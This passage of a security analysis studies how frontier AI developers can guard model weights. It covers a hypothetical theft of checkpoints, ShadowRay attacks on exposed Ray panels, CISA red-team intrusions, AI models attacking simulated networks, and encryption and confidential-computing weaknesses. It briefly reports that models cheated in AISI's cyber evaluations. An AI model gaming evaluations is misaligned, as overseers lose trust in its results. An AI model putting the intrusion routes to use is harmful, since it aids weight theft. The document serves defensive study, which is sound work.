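Mandiant calculates that the average time from the release of a fix to the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the fix was released. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few zero-days that attackers had used for months can lower it considerably, so it does not measure how long a company typically has to install an update.

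Installing an update promptly can keep out later attackers even if others exploited the flaw before the fix. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business platform, before SAP fixed it in April 2025. Mandiant's parent organisation tracked six more groups exploiting it after the fix, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups. A company that updated immediately could have avoided those six.

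Many companies are slow to fix known security flaws. The US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

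Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains the patching data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Each case in the data is one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% remained open in the long run. The median time from detecting a case to closing it was only nine days and had not changed. This is compatible with Verizon's figure of 43 days, because a company may fix most of its machines quickly but take much longer to reach the last ones, any one of which is enough for an intruder.

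The workload explains much of the decline. Qualys recorded 527.3 million cases in 2025, up from 68.7 million four years earlier. Companies closed more of them than ever and still fell behind. Abbasi concludes that people cannot keep up and that software should install fixes automatically. Qualys sells products for this purpose. Its data covers machines that its customers monitor, so the figures for neglected machines are probably worse. Qualys also starts measuring the delay only when CISA lists a flaw, by which time attackers are already exploiting it.

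By these figures, companies commonly leave a fix uninstalled for some weeks, as happened in the hypothetical intrusion. A frontier developer can install fixes faster than the average company, but updating a panel that runs long training jobs may interrupt them, which gives engineers a reason to wait.

Both reports use data that ends in 2025, so they capture little of the effect of the newest AI models. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Verizon found that attackers used AI mainly for familiar methods, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved rare techniques. In 2026 the concern shifted to AI helping attackers find and exploit flaws faster. CISA (2026) warned in June that AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a fix and the exploitation of the flaw. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive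 on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that the agency also considered the growing number of flaws that AI helps to find.

CISA did not say how much the interval had shrunk, but it did tighten the rules for federal agencies. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. These are flaws on exposed systems that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. Three days is one-fourteenth of the median in Verizon's data. The Hacktron researchers' use of AI against OpenAI's forum suggests that the short deadline is justified.

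AI also helps software makers find flaws before attackers do, which should eventually mean fewer zero-days. But each flaw they find means another update to install, and anyone who compares the old and new versions may be able to see where the flaw was. For companies already behind on updates, the first days after a release will probably become more dangerous before the number of undiscovered flaws falls.

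### How long intruders stay

An update doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. According to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*, CISA told agencies to consider whether a system might already be compromised. This matters especially in espionage cases, where intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days in 2025, nearly three times as long as the median organisation in Verizon's data took to fix a known exploited flaw.

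Mandiant's more widely quoted figure, the median time to detection across all its cases, is much shorter at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but far below the 416 of 2011. It includes extortion cases, in which the criminals themselves alert the victim, after a median of seven days. The median was nine days for companies that discovered the intrusion on their own and 25 for those that learned of it from someone else, such as the police or a security company. Slightly more than half of the victims found the first evidence themselves.

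For an AI developer worried about state-linked hackers, 122 days is the better guide, though it may still be too low. The calculation leaves out intruders who were never found, and it starts with the earliest surviving evidence, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Kutscher points out that the BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted so long that such companies no longer had records of how the hackers got in. Mandiant recommends keeping logs of administrators' activity for at least a year. With four months inside a network, a group could wait for a training run to finish and take the completed checkpoint instead of an early one.

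A company may have little time to act on an alarm, even when dwell times are long. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the specialists now install the other group's tools in advance. A minor malware alert can therefore be the first sign of a second, more serious intruder.

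### Why a training cluster's control panel is so valuable

Many AI projects manage their training jobs with Ray, a free framework developed mainly by Anyscale, which has named OpenAI, Amazon and Uber among Ray's users. Engineers submit a program through Ray's dashboard or the interface behind it, and Ray runs the program across the cluster.

Anyone else who can submit a job can do the same. An intruder usually has to find a flaw in an ordinary web server to make it run his code, but the panel is designed to run code. The jobs also need access to models and training data, and they often carry passwords or access tokens for storage, databases and outside services. With an open Ray panel, the group in the hypothetical intrusion would need no flaw in stage four and could find some of the credentials for stage five there.

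Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that by March 2024 attackers had found database passwords, private login keys for other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and Hugging Face on such machines. Many clusters ran with the highest administrator privileges. Most of the attackers in these attacks, which Oligo called ShadowRay, were stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo says they could also have stolen or altered models, but it documents no theft of a particular model. The attacks are good evidence of how much access an exposed panel can give an intruder, but they do little to show that anyone was looking for weights.

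The "shadow" in the name refers to a disagreement over whether Ray had a flaw. In late 2023 researchers reported five problems to Anyscale, which fixed four. The fifth was that Ray accepted jobs without a login. Anyscale replied that Ray was meant to run only inside a protected network and that users had to provide the protection. Because the flaw was officially disputed, many security scanners did not flag it. Some ready-made installation files also opened the dashboard to every network the machine was connected to. Anyscale's manual included the warning, but this did little to protect engineers who had copied those files.

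| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Earliest possible sign of the attacks |
| March 2024 | Oligo reports hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines |
| September 2024 | Possible start of a second campaign |
| November 2025 | Oligo counts more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers; Anyscale releases a version with an optional login |
| August 2026 | CISA lists another Ray flaw as exploited and gives federal agencies three days to fix it |

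*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes the second campaign. New attackers submitted jobs to open panels and then used Ray's own scheduling function to run their software on every machine in a cluster, so they needed no further flaw to move between machines. Some of their programs searched for cloud credentials. They distributed updates through an account on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, and within five days the attackers had a replacement running on its rival GitHub. GitHub removed that one on 17 November, and they were running again in less than a day.

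Lumelsky and Elbaz say that only a portion of the 230,000 exposed servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and that some were decoys set up by researchers. They compare the figure with "the few thousand" in their earlier research, but a chart caption in the same article puts the growth at tenfold, which is inconsistent with those numbers. Even a tenth of the total would be a large number of clusters open to strangers. However, internet scans can't find panels on internal networks, where a frontier developer's training panels should be. The scans therefore show that AI engineers often leave panels open, but not whether any particular frontier developer does.

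### What removing, locking and updating a panel achieve

Taking a panel off the internet stops attackers who scan for open ones, including those behind both ShadowRay campaigns, but not an intruder who is already inside the network. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) says that every machine within Ray's protected network is in effect authorised to submit work. In the hypothetical intrusion, the group could open the panel from the delivery area, which should have been outside that protected network.

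Saglam describes a flaw that exposed even a panel on a developer's own laptop. A malicious web page, or just an advertisement on one, could send commands through the developer's browser to a copy of Ray running on the same machine. The attack exploited a weak check on where requests came from, and it worked through Firefox and Safari but not Chrome. Such a laptop may hold an engineer's cloud credentials, so attackers could use the flaw to get into a company that had no panel on the internet. Anyscale fixed it in version 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025. CISA listed it as exploited nearly nine months later, when any victims would have been people who had not updated.

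The same version introduced login by token, a long secret that every request must include. A malicious web page cannot read or guess the token, so requiring one would have stopped this attack even without the fix. The login also stops an intruder on a neighbouring machine unless he finds a valid token, perhaps in a script or a job's settings. Anyscale left the login off by default, and in August 2026 it was still working towards making it standard. GitLab, which maintains a database of software flaws, warns that without the login anyone who can reach the panel over the network can run code on the cluster. Updating without turning on the login would fix the browser flaw but not the older problem behind ShadowRay.

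| Attack on the panel | Taken off the internet | Login required | Latest version installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger finds it by scanning | Stops it | Stops it | No effect by itself |
| Web page attacks it through a developer's browser | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Intruder uses it from another internal machine | No effect | Stops it unless he has a token | No effect by itself |
| Intruder exploits a flaw that bypasses the login | Stops only outsiders | No effect | Stops it if a fix exists |

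A zero-day in the panel would bypass both a login and prompt updates, so a developer also has to limit what the panel can do. Kutscher advises giving management systems the strictest access limits in the company. For a training cluster, this could mean that only a few administrators' machines can open the panel, and that each job gets a short-lived credential for only the files it needs. A group that took over the panel would then have to wait for a job that reads the right checkpoint or submit one itself. Submitting one would leave a record under an account that had no reason to request that checkpoint.

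## Authorised attack exercises: how well segmentation and detection hold

Access segmentation means dividing networks and permissions so that one compromised account or machine does not give access to the rest. Examples include limiting who can open a control panel and giving each job its own short-lived credential. Break-in statistics mostly cover how intruders got in and how long they stayed, so they show little about whether such divisions hold. Red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a real organisation with its permission and then explain what they reached, are more useful for this. More recently, government researchers have also had AI models attack simulated company networks.

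### How a developer can divide its network

On a flat network, nearly any machine can contact any other. A developer might split its network into three segments: one for mail, documents and laptops, one for research code and experiments, and one for stored checkpoints and the machines that load them. Firewalls between the segments allow only a short list of connections. A researcher could then submit a job to the training cluster but couldn't open the checkpoint storage.

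Segmentation achieves little if one password works everywhere, so the company has to divide permissions too. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access their work requires. A central service can check each job and give it an access token that expires after, say, an hour. An intruder who copies the token has at most an hour to use it. He has to stay on the machine to get another, which gives the company more chances to notice him.

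Two-person approval is for the rarer cases in which somebody wants to read or copy weights directly. It could work like this:

1. An engineer asks for a particular checkpoint and states why she needs it and for how long.
2. A colleague who knows the work checks the request and approves it with his own hardware security key.
3. The system issues a credential for that one file, which works only on an approved machine.
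4. It records the request, the approval and every read, and withdraws the access when the time is up.

With dual authorisation, an intruder who controls the engineer's account also has to deceive or compromise a second person. Thiergart and colleagues include this control for critical operations on protected models. Nobody will approve every load of the weights, though, because servers load them whenever they start, often at night. The two people can instead approve the serving program once, and the storage can refuse any other version. Approval also becomes a formality if a colleague receives fifty requests a day.

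A thief with an administrator's account could switch off the firewalls, the token service and the approval system. Administrators therefore need separate accounts for managing these systems, on computers they don't use for mail or browsing. Whoever runs the approval system should not also run the checkpoint storage.

### The hypothetical intrusion on a flat and a segmented network

| Stage | Flat network | Segmented network |
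|---|---|---|
| 1. Research on staff | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 2. Phishing | The manager's laptop can contact research machines, though her account doesn't open them | Her laptop can contact only office systems |
| 3. Compromised supplier | The delivery account connects to internal machines | The account can only drop off files |
| 4. Control panel | Opens from the delivery area | Opens only from a few administrators' computers |
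| 5. Lateral movement | Stored credentials open one machine after another | Each credential covers one job and soon expires |
| 6. Collection | One account reads every checkpoint | Direct copying takes a second person's approval |
| 7. Exfiltration | The collecting machine has an internet connection | The copies must cross other networks first |

Segmentation stops this particular plan at stage four, though the group keeps the fine-tuning data it copied at the labelling firm.

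A state-linked group would look for another way in, probably through an administrator. Phishing her would not be enough, because she reads her mail on a different computer from the one she uses to open the panel. The group would have to get from the first computer to the second, or use a zero-day against the firewall between them. Either is possible, but an administrator's computer normally contacts few machines, so a new connection stands out. Further in, the group would have to keep requesting tokens, and to copy a checkpoint directly it would have to send a false request to a person.

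All this assumes that the company has set up every barrier correctly and kept it that way.

### How CISA's red teams got in

CISA published its first advisory about its red teams' work in 2023 and has published few since. Three of the later advisories cover four targets. In its 2023 SILENTSHIELD exercise, CISA imitated state hackers attacking a large federal agency, without warning the defenders. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month attack that a critical infrastructure organisation asked CISA to carry out. In August 2026 CISA reported on two simultaneous exercises, one at a government organisation and one at a water utility. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) summarises both.

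| Target | Way in | What the team reached | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Unpatched web server; separately, phishing | The whole Windows network and a machine at a partner organisation | None by the security team in five months |
| Critical infrastructure organisation | A hidden access program left over from earlier security testing | The Windows network within about two weeks; several sensitive business systems | Partial, after CISA reported the hole |
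| Government organisation | Default password on a web application, then phishing from an internal address | The Windows network, the cloud and all the targeted business systems | None |
| Water utility | Phishing | Three workstations; much more after the utility granted access | Within minutes |

The routes resemble those in the hypothetical intrusion. The federal agency had left a known flaw in its web server unpatched for three months. After the team told a few trusted insiders about it, the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix. At the critical infrastructure organisation, security staff had reported the outdated software that let the team in, but management had accepted the risk.

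Phishing failed once, at the critical infrastructure organisation. The team wrote to 13 people there, and one of them ran two malicious files, but a security product blocked both. The team hadn't tested the files against that product because it didn't know about it. A state-linked group could make the same mistake, so a company has reason not to publicise which defences it uses.

### Which barriers held

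The team that broke into the federal agency's web server soon controlled that whole section of the network, which ran the Solaris operating system. It couldn't get from there into the Windows network because it had no Windows credentials. The network's design was not the barrier, since CISA found that internal servers could contact almost any other machine. The team later obtained Windows credentials elsewhere and used them to cross between the two sections unnoticed.

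The red team got those credentials by phishing one employee and searching shared drives from that employee's workstation. A former employee had left a file of passwords on an open drive. Two of the accounts had broad administrative rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. Short-lived credentials would have expired before the red team found the file.

The federal agency had also begun to separate its administrators by giving those who managed workstations and those who managed servers different gateway machines. But the most powerful administrators sometimes shared a gateway with the server administrators. The team took over that gateway, waited for one of the most powerful administrators to log in, and used the open session to take control of the whole Windows network. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. An AI developer could make the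 same mistake if the people who run its research servers and those who run its checkpoint storage log in through the same machine.

At the critical infrastructure organisation, passwords were strong enough that the team failed to crack any of the 115 service accounts it targeted, but it found 61 private login keys on a shared drive. It also gained full control of hundreds of servers through two highly privileged accounts. The team reached a server that administrators used to manage other machines automatically, much like the training cluster's control panel. From there it got into six sensitive systems, each on a separate part of the network. This is good evidence that a management server can undo segmentation if it can reach every segment.

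One barrier at that organisation did hold. The team never found a path into the private network of operational technology, the devices that control physical equipment, even though it controlled the Windows network and had taken over the computers of several administrators and operators. It did open a page that displayed alarms and system status, and it could tamper with data from the equipment. Its time was running out by then, so a longer attack might have succeeded.

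A developer could cut off a store of old checkpoints in much the same way, but not a model in public use.

The red team used credentials from another server to log in to the bastion host, a guarded gateway in front of the water utility's control network. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the team's program could not run there because the gateway had no outgoing internet connection, and the security staff then isolated the machine. Neither measure required anyone to recognise the program as malicious.

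Neither organisation in the 2026 exercises had placed conditions on logins by programs and service accounts, and the team used this gap to read email across both organisations. At the government organisation, it also found cloud credentials with no expiry date. The missing login conditions matter particularly for an AI developer's checkpoints, because login rules that apply only to people would miss most of the accounts that read them.

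### Alarms that nobody answered

The federal agency's security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff did not always check such alerts as part of their daily routine. Some system administrators noticed odd traffic and investigated for weeks without the central security team knowing. The red team could see them searching and re-established its access elsewhere. A bug also caused one of the red team's tools to send 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon, nearly the size of the ten-gigabyte fine-tuning set, and no alarm marked it as unusual.

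WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that the two organisations in the 2026 exercises faced nearly identical methods. At the government organisation, the real alerts were rated low or medium severity and were buried among thousands of false ones, some rated higher. Staff examined alerts from one server that the red team had attacked. Paganini reports that they couldn't work out who owned the server or what it did, and marked the alerts as false. The red team checked the security staff's email and found that nobody suspected anything.

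At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and security staff cut off the affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The utility then gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, and the team used it to take full control of the Windows network and enter the cloud. Starks is therefore right that the utility passed and the government organisation failed, and Paganini is right that the team compromised both. The utility was much better than the government organisation at catching an intruder on entry, but its internal network was not much harder to move through. A state-linked group that lost three workstations in 20 minutes would change its tools and try phishing other employees.

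Two organisations are too few to show exactly what made the difference. Still, most security teams could not work through an alert queue with thousands of false entries. After SILENTSHIELD, CISA had already recommended dealing with this by recording normal activity and flagging departures from it, instead of searching for known malicious tools. This worked at the critical infrastructure organisation, where staff discovered the intruders on the management server because somebody was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long. In a real attack, they would then have had to shut the server down, causing downtime for hundreds of systems. An AI developer that found an intruder on its training cluster would face the same choice in the middle of an expensive run.

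That organisation's result makes its defenders look slightly better than they were, because they started hunting only after CISA had told them about the vulnerability. They then removed the team from all but four machines. Near the end, the team tested individual alerts. When it created new accounts with top administrative rights, no alert appeared, because somebody had switched it off. The organisation switched it back on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared.

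In another test, the team tried to send out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data. A web gateway probably blocked the first attempt. The team then sent the data in 100-megabyte blocks and got all of it out, and the organisation cut off the destination some hours later. Limiting the size of each transfer therefore isn't enough unless the company also tracks the total each machine sends. At that block size, the fine-tuning set would take 100 blocks and the two-terabyte checkpoint 20,000, so defenders would have far more time to notice the checkpoint being sent.

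### AI models on a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network, so the test corresponds mainly to stage five of the hypothetical intrusion and leaves out the phishing.

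Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

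The attempts are cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier.

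These runs had no defenders, the network lacked the security software a company would use, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but that the test can't show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI plans to build networks with live monitoring and response, but no title on its blog up to late October 2026 announced results from one. AISI also found in July that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to read completion rates too literally.

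In September 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen let 18 American and Chinese models attack a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When the firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, software that supports a model during an intrusion, that model matched the leader. Ranking models without a harness can therefore understate what a group with some engineering skill could do with a mediocre one.

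### How many groups could now attempt it

In 2024, RAND scored a criminal syndicate as far more likely than an amateur or a lone professional to expand its access after entry. Much of the difference was skill, which a model can now partly supply. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, as Mythos Preview's results suggest for an undefended network, ten attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Even if each attempt cost ten times as much as an Opus run, all ten would cost $8,500, within the $10,000 that RAND allows a lone professional.

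The calculation doesn't hold on a monitored network. A group that needs ten attempts to succeed fails nine times first, and each failure can alert the defenders. The water utility's staff reacted to the first attempt within minutes. Skill at avoiding detection, which the simulations don't measure, therefore still distinguishes a state-linked group from a lone hacker with a good AI model.

Developers can restrict their strongest models, but this only helps for a limited time because nobody can restrict open models after release. AISI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in much of 2025. If the seven-month gap on simulated networks held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026. AISI warns against such projections because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. It also found that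 Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading American ones.

AI models are getting better at carrying out cyber tasks on their own, but it is less clear when they will reach a given level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend.

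More groups can probably cross a weakly defended network now than in 2024, including some that RAND would have placed below a syndicate. The labelling firm may well have such a network, but a frontier developer should not. The number of groups able to steal fine-tuning data from a supplier has therefore probably grown faster than the number able to steal a checkpoint from its owner. Defenders can use the same models. AISI had several of them search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes over two weeks, and it found and fixed several real ones.

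### The exercise still missing from the public record

None of the four organisations in these CISA exercises was an AI developer. Their networks centred on Windows accounts and office computers, whereas a developer's weights sit on large clusters where thousands of similar machines read the same files. It's unclear whether any developer has published an exercise in which a hired team tried to take its weights. The partly authorised Hacktron intrusion stopped at OpenAI's code. In July 2026 AISI described attacks on frontier companies' internal monitors, but those monitors watch AI models, and the attacks didn't test the whole route to the weights.

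For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would improve AI security most. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. The specifications would cover AI systems and the infrastructure beneath them, with attackers matched to a realistic opponent. The paper discloses that Gekker works for Irregular, which sells such exercises. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

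A successful exercise proves that a path existed that day, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that a state would fail too. Red teams work to a deadline, report dangerous holes as soon as they find them and mostly exploit flaws that are already public, while a state can wait years and save a zero-day for the last barrier. A developer could compensate by starting the team inside, as the water utility did, and giving it an administrator's account or a working zero-day. It could also plant a full-size dummy checkpoint for the team to steal. The published test at the critical infrastructure organisation used 1 gigabyte, 1/2,000 of the two-terabyte checkpoint.

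## What encrypting checkpoints protects, and what it does not

The large cloud services encrypt stored files by default, so an intruder who moves through a developer's internal network will almost certainly find the checkpoints encrypted. This may not slow him down, because the storage system decrypts them if he reads them through an account that is allowed to load models.

### From the disk to the chip

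Encryption scrambles data with a secret number, the key, and only someone with the key can unscramble it. The usual cipher for stored files is AES, with keys of 128 or 256 bits. A billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key. A thief will therefore look for the key, or for a place where the weights are already decrypted.

Details differ between systems, but a checkpoint commonly takes this route:

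1. The training job sends the checkpoint to storage over an encrypted connection.
2. The storage service generates a random data key and encrypts the file with it.
3. A separate key management system encrypts the data key with a master key. The storage service keeps the encrypted data key beside the file and deletes the plain one.
4. When a server asks for the checkpoint, the storage service checks that its account may read the file. The key management system checks that the account may use the key, decrypts the data key and records the request.
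5. The storage service decrypts the file and sends it over another encrypted connection.
6. The server holds the weights in its ordinary memory for a moment and copies them to the AI chips, where they stay for as long as the model runs.

| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disks and backups | Yes | Accounts that may read the file and use the key |
| The network | Usually | The machines at both ends |
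| The server's memory during loading | Only with special hardware | Anyone who controls the server |
| The AI chips during use | Normally not | The running program and, without special hardware, anyone who controls the server |

Encrypting stored checkpoints works well against someone who steals a disk, buys a discarded one or copies files from a backup without permission to use the key. In the hypothetical intrusion, the group gets past the encryption at stage five by taking over an account that can both read the storage and obtain keys. The encryption then no longer protects the weights, though the key system still logs the use of the key.

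A company that rents storage can also encrypt checkpoints before uploading them, so that the cloud company's storage staff never have a usable key. The training jobs and servers then have to obtain the key themselves, using credentials that the intruder is already looking for.

### Guarding the keys

Companies can keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally and does not export the key. An intruder with an administrator's account can use the device to decrypt something, but he can't copy the master key. He has to send the device a new request each time, and the company can revoke his access.

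The data key is a weaker point because in this design it does leave the device. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the two-terabyte checkpoint needs only this key to decrypt it. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, about one 60-billionth the size of the checkpoint, so no practical limit on outgoing data would prevent its theft.

Splitting the checkpoint into 1,000 files with separate data keys would force a thief to make 1,000 key requests. An account that normally opens three files a day would stand out. But a server that loads the whole model also makes 1,000 requests, and 200 servers restarting after an update make 200,000. A limit on the number of requests is therefore useful mainly for people's accounts. For servers, the company needs a rule about which machines may request keys, and through which program.

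After a break-in, a company can easily make the mistake of changing only the master key. This is quick because the system re-encrypts only the small data keys, not the two-terabyte checkpoint, but a thief who copied a data key can still open every file encrypted with it. To prevent that, the company has to re-encrypt the checkpoint with new data keys and delete the old copies, including those in backups. This doesn't protect any copy the thief has already taken and can decrypt.

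### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

In May and June 2023 the China-linked group Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most detailed public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

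The group had a key of the kind Microsoft's login system used to sign access tokens. The key couldn't decrypt anything, but it let the group make tokens in other people's names. The mail server then opened those people's mail as it would have for them, so the group didn't have to break the encryption on any mailbox.

Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should not have worked on government mail. A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens made it work on essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, the company's mail service for organisations. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys.

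The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had written their own alert, based on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. They investigated even though the alert had given false alarms before and the intrusion could have been mistaken for normal activity.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including one involving a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most likely source was a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which staff had moved to a less protected network. Microsoft had not found a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen and lacked the logs to find out.

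An AI developer's login system also has signing keys. An intruder who stole the right one could issue a token in the name of a serving job and use it to request a checkpoint. The storage system would decrypt the checkpoint, and the key system would log what looked like a server starting up. The signing key is a better target than any single checkpoint's key because it would also give access to later models.

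The measures the Board said would have helped apply fairly directly to AI developers. Automatic key replacement, or just an alarm about old keys, would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. Microsoft could also have looked for tokens that did not match how its own system generates them. Google had already made these changes where it could. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* quotes the Board on Google's automatic key replacement and shorter token validity periods. A developer could go further and record every token it issues, so that any token without a record must be a forgery.

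Storm-0558 tried to phish its way back into the same mailboxes almost immediately after Microsoft revoked the stolen key. Revoking a key therefore works if someone knows it has been stolen.

### Keeping weights encrypted from the server's own administrators

Key management can't protect weights that a server has already decrypted. Confidential computing, one of the SL4 measures, is meant to close this gap. For a model, it works roughly like this:

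1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The developer's key service sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint, which produces a report called an attestation.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software.
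5. If both are right, it sends the checkpoint's data key in a form that only the protected program can open.
6. The weights travel through the server's ordinary memory still encrypted. The program decrypts them inside the protected area and encrypts sensitive data again before it leaves.

In the hypothetical intrusion, the group could still start a job from the control panel, but its own copying program would have the wrong fingerprint and get no key. The group would need to get its program approved or find a flaw in an approved one, because attestation proves only which program started, not that the program is sound.

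This helps less when the software changes often. A company might release new serving software once a week, and two people can review each release. Researchers may change their code ten times a day. If the company approves those changes automatically so they can keep working, it will also approve the intruder's program.

Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues examined what was still missing for the top security level. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, isolating memory and checking code depended on a protected area in the server's main processor. The researchers want the AI chip to be able to block access from the rest of the machine by itself. They also want protection against physical tampering, since the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory during computation.

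A less obvious gap is that an intruder might extract the weights by combining approved operations that are harmless individually, such as reading a block of memory, rearranging it and returning a result. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to have the chip's built-in software check the sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the main processor at all. The other is for the developer to merge small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

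Protecting one chip isn't enough for the two-terabyte model, because it runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next system, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing across a full rack of 72 chips.

Confidential computing appears to slow models only slightly, at least on one chip. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical requests to language models on an H100, and almost none for the largest model and the longest texts. The delay came mainly from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, not from the calculations, so it mattered less when the chip spent longer calculating. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model spread over dozens of chips has far more traffic to encrypt, and the result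 is weak evidence about training.

### Attacks on the protective hardware

In October 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. All three required someone to open the server and place a small device between the processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

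WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. To save time, the processors encrypt the same value at the same address identically each time, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. Both attacks extracted attestation keys, the private keys a machine uses to prove that it is protected. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass the check in step 4, and the key service would then send that computer the key to the weights. TEE.fail showed that this also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, although the researchers had not attacked the chips themselves. This is a practical reason for the complaint about Blackwell's dependence on the main processor.

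Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers abroad, but less reassuring for an AI developer, because a state can bribe a data centre technician or intercept a server during delivery. The developer can make the attack harder by accepting attestations only from chips in its own inventory. A key extracted from a server the thief bought would then be useless, and he would have to open a machine containing one of those chips in a guarded building.

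StackWarp, which researchers at the German institute CISPA published in January 2026, worked on AMD processors without physical access. The attacker needed administrator control of the server, which the group in the hypothetical intrusion might have after stage five. The researchers could interfere with a protected program and recover a private key from it. AMD treated this one as a flaw and issued updates. Protective hardware therefore needs patching, and a key service should not release keys to machines that run outdated versions.

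These were laboratory demonstrations, and none involved a frontier model's weights. They are still good evidence that confidential computing should be one barrier among several, especially where outsiders have physical access to the machines.

### Keeping an encrypted copy for later

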